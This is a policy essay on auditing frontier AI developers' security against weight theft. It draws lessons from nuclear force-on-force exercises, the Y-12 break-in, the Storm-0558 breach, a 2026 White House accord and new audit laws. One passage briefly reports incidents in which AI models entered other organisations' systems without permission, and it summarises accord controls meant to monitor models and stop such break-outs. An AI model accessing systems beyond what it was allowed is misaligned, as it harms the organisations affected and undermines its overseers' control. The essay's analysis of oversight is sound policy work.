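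Results used to be much worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants under an earlier programme, and 27 had failed to stop the mock attackers, even though their owners knew the tests were coming and had strengthened security beforehand. Those plants would presumably have done well in an audit of their paperwork. The earlier and later results are not directly comparable, because the assumed threat and the exercises have both changed, but the early failures gave the NRC evidence it had not got from any checklist.

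A single exercise is weak evidence of how secure an individual site is. A plant that would fail to stop one attack in five has an 80 per cent chance of passing one exercise and about a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of passing three in a row. With one exercise every three years, a seriously weak plant could easily go nine years without failing an exercise.

The NRC is giving owners more control over the exercises. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) sets out changes that the commissioners approved in April 2026. Exercise results will be used to learn and correct weaknesses, owners will have a larger role in writing the scenarios, and after the current three-year cycle the NRC will switch to observing exercises that the owners run. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC will drop labels such as "effective" and "ineffective",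 and that annual inspection hours for the programme will fall from 287 to between 149 and 170.

Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told the magazine that the labels had created a win-or-lose mentality. He said that owners know their plants best and can make the scenarios more realistic, and that the NRC will still choose the target. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* adds that the agency must approve any scenario an owner writes. Groom has a point about learning, because people hide mistakes that would earn them a bad grade. But Congress and the public would lose the one number that shows whether guards stop attackers. The NRC could keep the number and still discuss the mistakes without blame.

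Owners running their own exercises will also need attackers who want to win. In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers, although Wackenhut also guarded nearly half of the country's plants.

| Scheme | Who checks | Who pays | How often | What they test | What the public sees | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
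| SOC 2 | Accounting firm the company picks | The company | Usually yearly | Controls the company describes | Usually only that a report exists | Customers' trust |
| ISO 27001 | Accredited certification body | The company | Yearly visits, renewal every three years | Risk management | The certificate | The certificate |
| FedRAMP | Accredited assessor | The company | Yearly, with monthly reports | Set controls, plus a penetration test | A list of approved services | Federal customers |
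| CMMC level 2 | Mostly the company itself for now | The company | Every three years, with yearly confirmation | 110 requirements | Very little | Contracts, or a fraud case |
| Grid standards | Regional bodies under NERC | Electricity users | About every three years for major operators | Compliance with the standards | Almost nothing on security since 2020 | Fines and required repairs |
| Cleared contractors | A defence agency | The government | By risk, normally at most yearly | Compliance and protection of specific secrets | Very little | The clearance |
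| Force-on-force | The NRC, with owners taking over after the current cycle | Plant owners, through fees | Every three years | Defence against a mock attack | National totals | Repairs, extra inspections, in theory closure |

### Y-12

In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the wall and hammered at it before a guard confronted them. Y-12 had everything an auditor would look for, including sensors, cameras, armed guards and a long record of inspections and exercises.

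In June 2003, guards at Y-12 did better in a set of mock attacks than computer modelling had predicted. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that two of them had seen simulations of the attacks beforehand, and called the results tainted and unreliable. Guards also described similar cheating at the site going back to the 1980s.

After the break-in, the inspector general found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to alarms. A camera covering the area had been broken for about six months, and repairs to other equipment had fallen behind. Managers had used extra patrols to make up for broken equipment for so long that this had become normal. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. Federal officials relied heavily on the contractors' reports on their own performance, and neither they nor the contractors acted on the early signs of trouble.

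A few weeks later, an inspector examining the site's security found a copy of an upcoming knowledge test, with the answers, in a guard's patrol vehicle. Managers had circulated it among the people due to take it.

For data centres, who runs a test matters as much as what kind of test it is. The 2003 exercise was a performance test, but it still misled the department because the guards knew too much about it. A developer's security team should not know when its egress limits will be tested. A few senior people must know, so that nobody mistakes the test for a real attack and calls the FBI.

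### Storm-0558

Microsoft's cloud had SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and FedRAMP approval in May 2023, when a group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading its customers' email. The group had obtained a digital signing key and used it to forge proof of identity. It reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

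The State Department noticed first, through an alert it had written itself. The alert depended on detailed logs that Microsoft sold only to customers on its more expensive plans.

In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. The company had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021 after the process caused a large outage, and had not yet automated the work. This protected availability at the expense of confidentiality. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it work for organisations' accounts too. Microsoft never established how the intruders got the key. The board found that other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked.

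The old key stayed in use through roughly two years of annual audits. Auditors checking the government's email service may have had no reason to examine the consumer sign-in system, although a weakness there opened the email service. The board recommended that FedRAMP re-examine older approvals periodically and hold special reviews after major incidents. AI developers face the same problem, because an intruder might reach the weights through a system that no auditor was asked to examine.

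The certificates are still useful because they require a company to document its practices, assign responsibility and fix common faults, which keeps out many intruders. But Microsoft held several of the world's best-known certificates, and even together they did not show whether it could keep out a foreign state.

### What AI companies can show

OpenAI and Anthropic list SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Anthropic also announced in January 2025 that it had met ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems responsibly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host many of the models, have the same two security credentials, and parts of their clouds have FedRAMP approval at the highest level.

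These documents mostly concern the products customers buy, and can help a bank, for example, decide whether its prompts are safe with a developer. The full reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether they cover training clusters, checkpoint storage or researchers' machines. The general standards behind them do not require anyone to count copies of weights or to limit how fast data can leave.

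Shared ownership creates another gap in audits. A SOC 2 report may leave out the audited company's suppliers and refer readers to the suppliers' own reports. At a site like Abilene, the developer, the cloud company and the landlord could each have a clean report on their own part even if nobody had tested the connections between them.

No outside body appears to have published a test of whether an attacker could steal a frontier developer's weights. The review of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. Developers hire penetration testers but have not published results that would let an outsider place a developer on RAND's scale.

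### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
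2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

Banks use a similar arrangement. An advantage is that the auditor can report to someone besides the managers whose work is under review. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty.

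The companies agreed on dates in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

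The accord is mainly about what models do. The White House statement refers to models that "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which fits the year's incidents, including four in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission. A company could meet such commitments without asking its auditor whether a spy could copy the weights. Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres hold many of the copies, are not among the six companies. Still, the six must write instructions for their new auditors this month, and they could include weight theft.

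### Audits required by law

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that a law signed in July makes Illinois the first state to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, starting in January 2028. Each developer must publish a safety framework, much as in California, including how it secures unreleased weights. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied and explains each departure. Auditors must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

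New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar requirement, but legislators removed it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to determine whether they had followed their own published frameworks, which would have to cover the cyber security of weights. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer could not pass the audit by promising very little.

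Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough, and would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier would have to tell the government within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Each violation could cost $1 million a day.

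Neither check has to include a mock attack, but the department could require one, because verifiers would propose their methods when they applied for a licence. The bill also measures adequacy by catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or at least $1 billion in property damage. A verifier might therefore give little attention to a theft that mainly helped a rival company, although the developer would have to report any unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours.

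Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising so far because it licenses verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. The bill would override state audit rules such as Illinois's. The main complaint, which Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports from several analysts, is that it would do so before the federal system existed.

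In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Auditors paid by the audited

An auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in which some factories received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose readings other inspectors rechecked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that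 a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

The FRONTIER Act only partly secures auditors' independence from developers. It bars financial ties between auditor and developer and forbids payment that depends on the result. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, and Congress's audit agency would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But the developer would still choose its auditor and could replace it after a harsh report. Congress could fix this by having the Commerce Department assign auditors and pay them from a levy, as the grid and nuclear regulators do with their own inspectors.

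### Too few testers

Few people can imitate a foreign intelligence service, know how AI clusters work and have no ties to the companies that build them. Audit schemes run short of even ordinary assessors. CMMC had around 100 authorised assessment organisations in late 2025, while the Pentagon expected more than 70,000 companies to need them. The NRC relies on contractors for some of its cyber security inspections, and its commissioners have asked whether NRC staff could take over by 2029. Under the accord, six companies will be looking for auditors in the same few weeks.

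The shortage is less severe than it looks because there are few frontier developers. If a dozen companies each had one serious test a year, they might need only a handful of teams. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract parts of its work to specialists while remaining responsible for all of it. The government would probably have to lend its own testers for tests that imitate attackers at OC4 and OC5.

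### Findings that must stay secret

An audit report that shows how a model could be stolen would be useful to thieves. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to read documents on site and restrict their note-taking, which keeps the findings in fewer places. Because these limits can also hamper an audit, auditors would have to describe any significant ones in their reports.

Secrecy also protects poor performers. Under the Illinois law, developers publish a redacted report, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. A developer could redact the worst finding, and nobody in government might ever read it. The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether the government receives the full report. One clause requires developers to send the Commerce Department the redacted audit report, while another requires an unredacted copy of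 anything they redact before publishing.

The Bank of England's CBEST scheme is a workable compromise between secrecy and disclosure. Specialist testers imitate real attackers against a bank's live systems. The regulator sees the results, and the Bank of England publishes common weaknesses without naming anyone. An AI regulator could also publish the date of each test, the systems it covered, the class of attacker it imitated and whether the developer had fixed the faults. This information would not help a thief much, and customers could at least see which developers had never faced a serious test.

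### Systems that change every week

Developers release models every few weeks, move them between data centres and rewrite their own tools, so a certificate based on a yearly audit may describe a system that no longer exists.

Some schemes already deal with part of this. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers months instead of a day. FedRAMP requires monthly reports and an extra assessment before major changes, and its newer version, 20x, relies more on automated evidence. Software can check every hour whether an egress limit is still in place or whether someone has added a name to the access list, but it cannot easily determine whether staff would believe an alarm.

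As with isolation tests for new models, developers should run other tests after changes as well as on a schedule. A developer could repeat the relevant test whenever it opened a site or moved weights to a new host. Between these tests, it could run small unannounced trials, such as trying to send a dummy file past the limit on a Sunday night. These trials cost little, and passing 50 of them is better evidence that a defence works than passing a single exercise three years ago.
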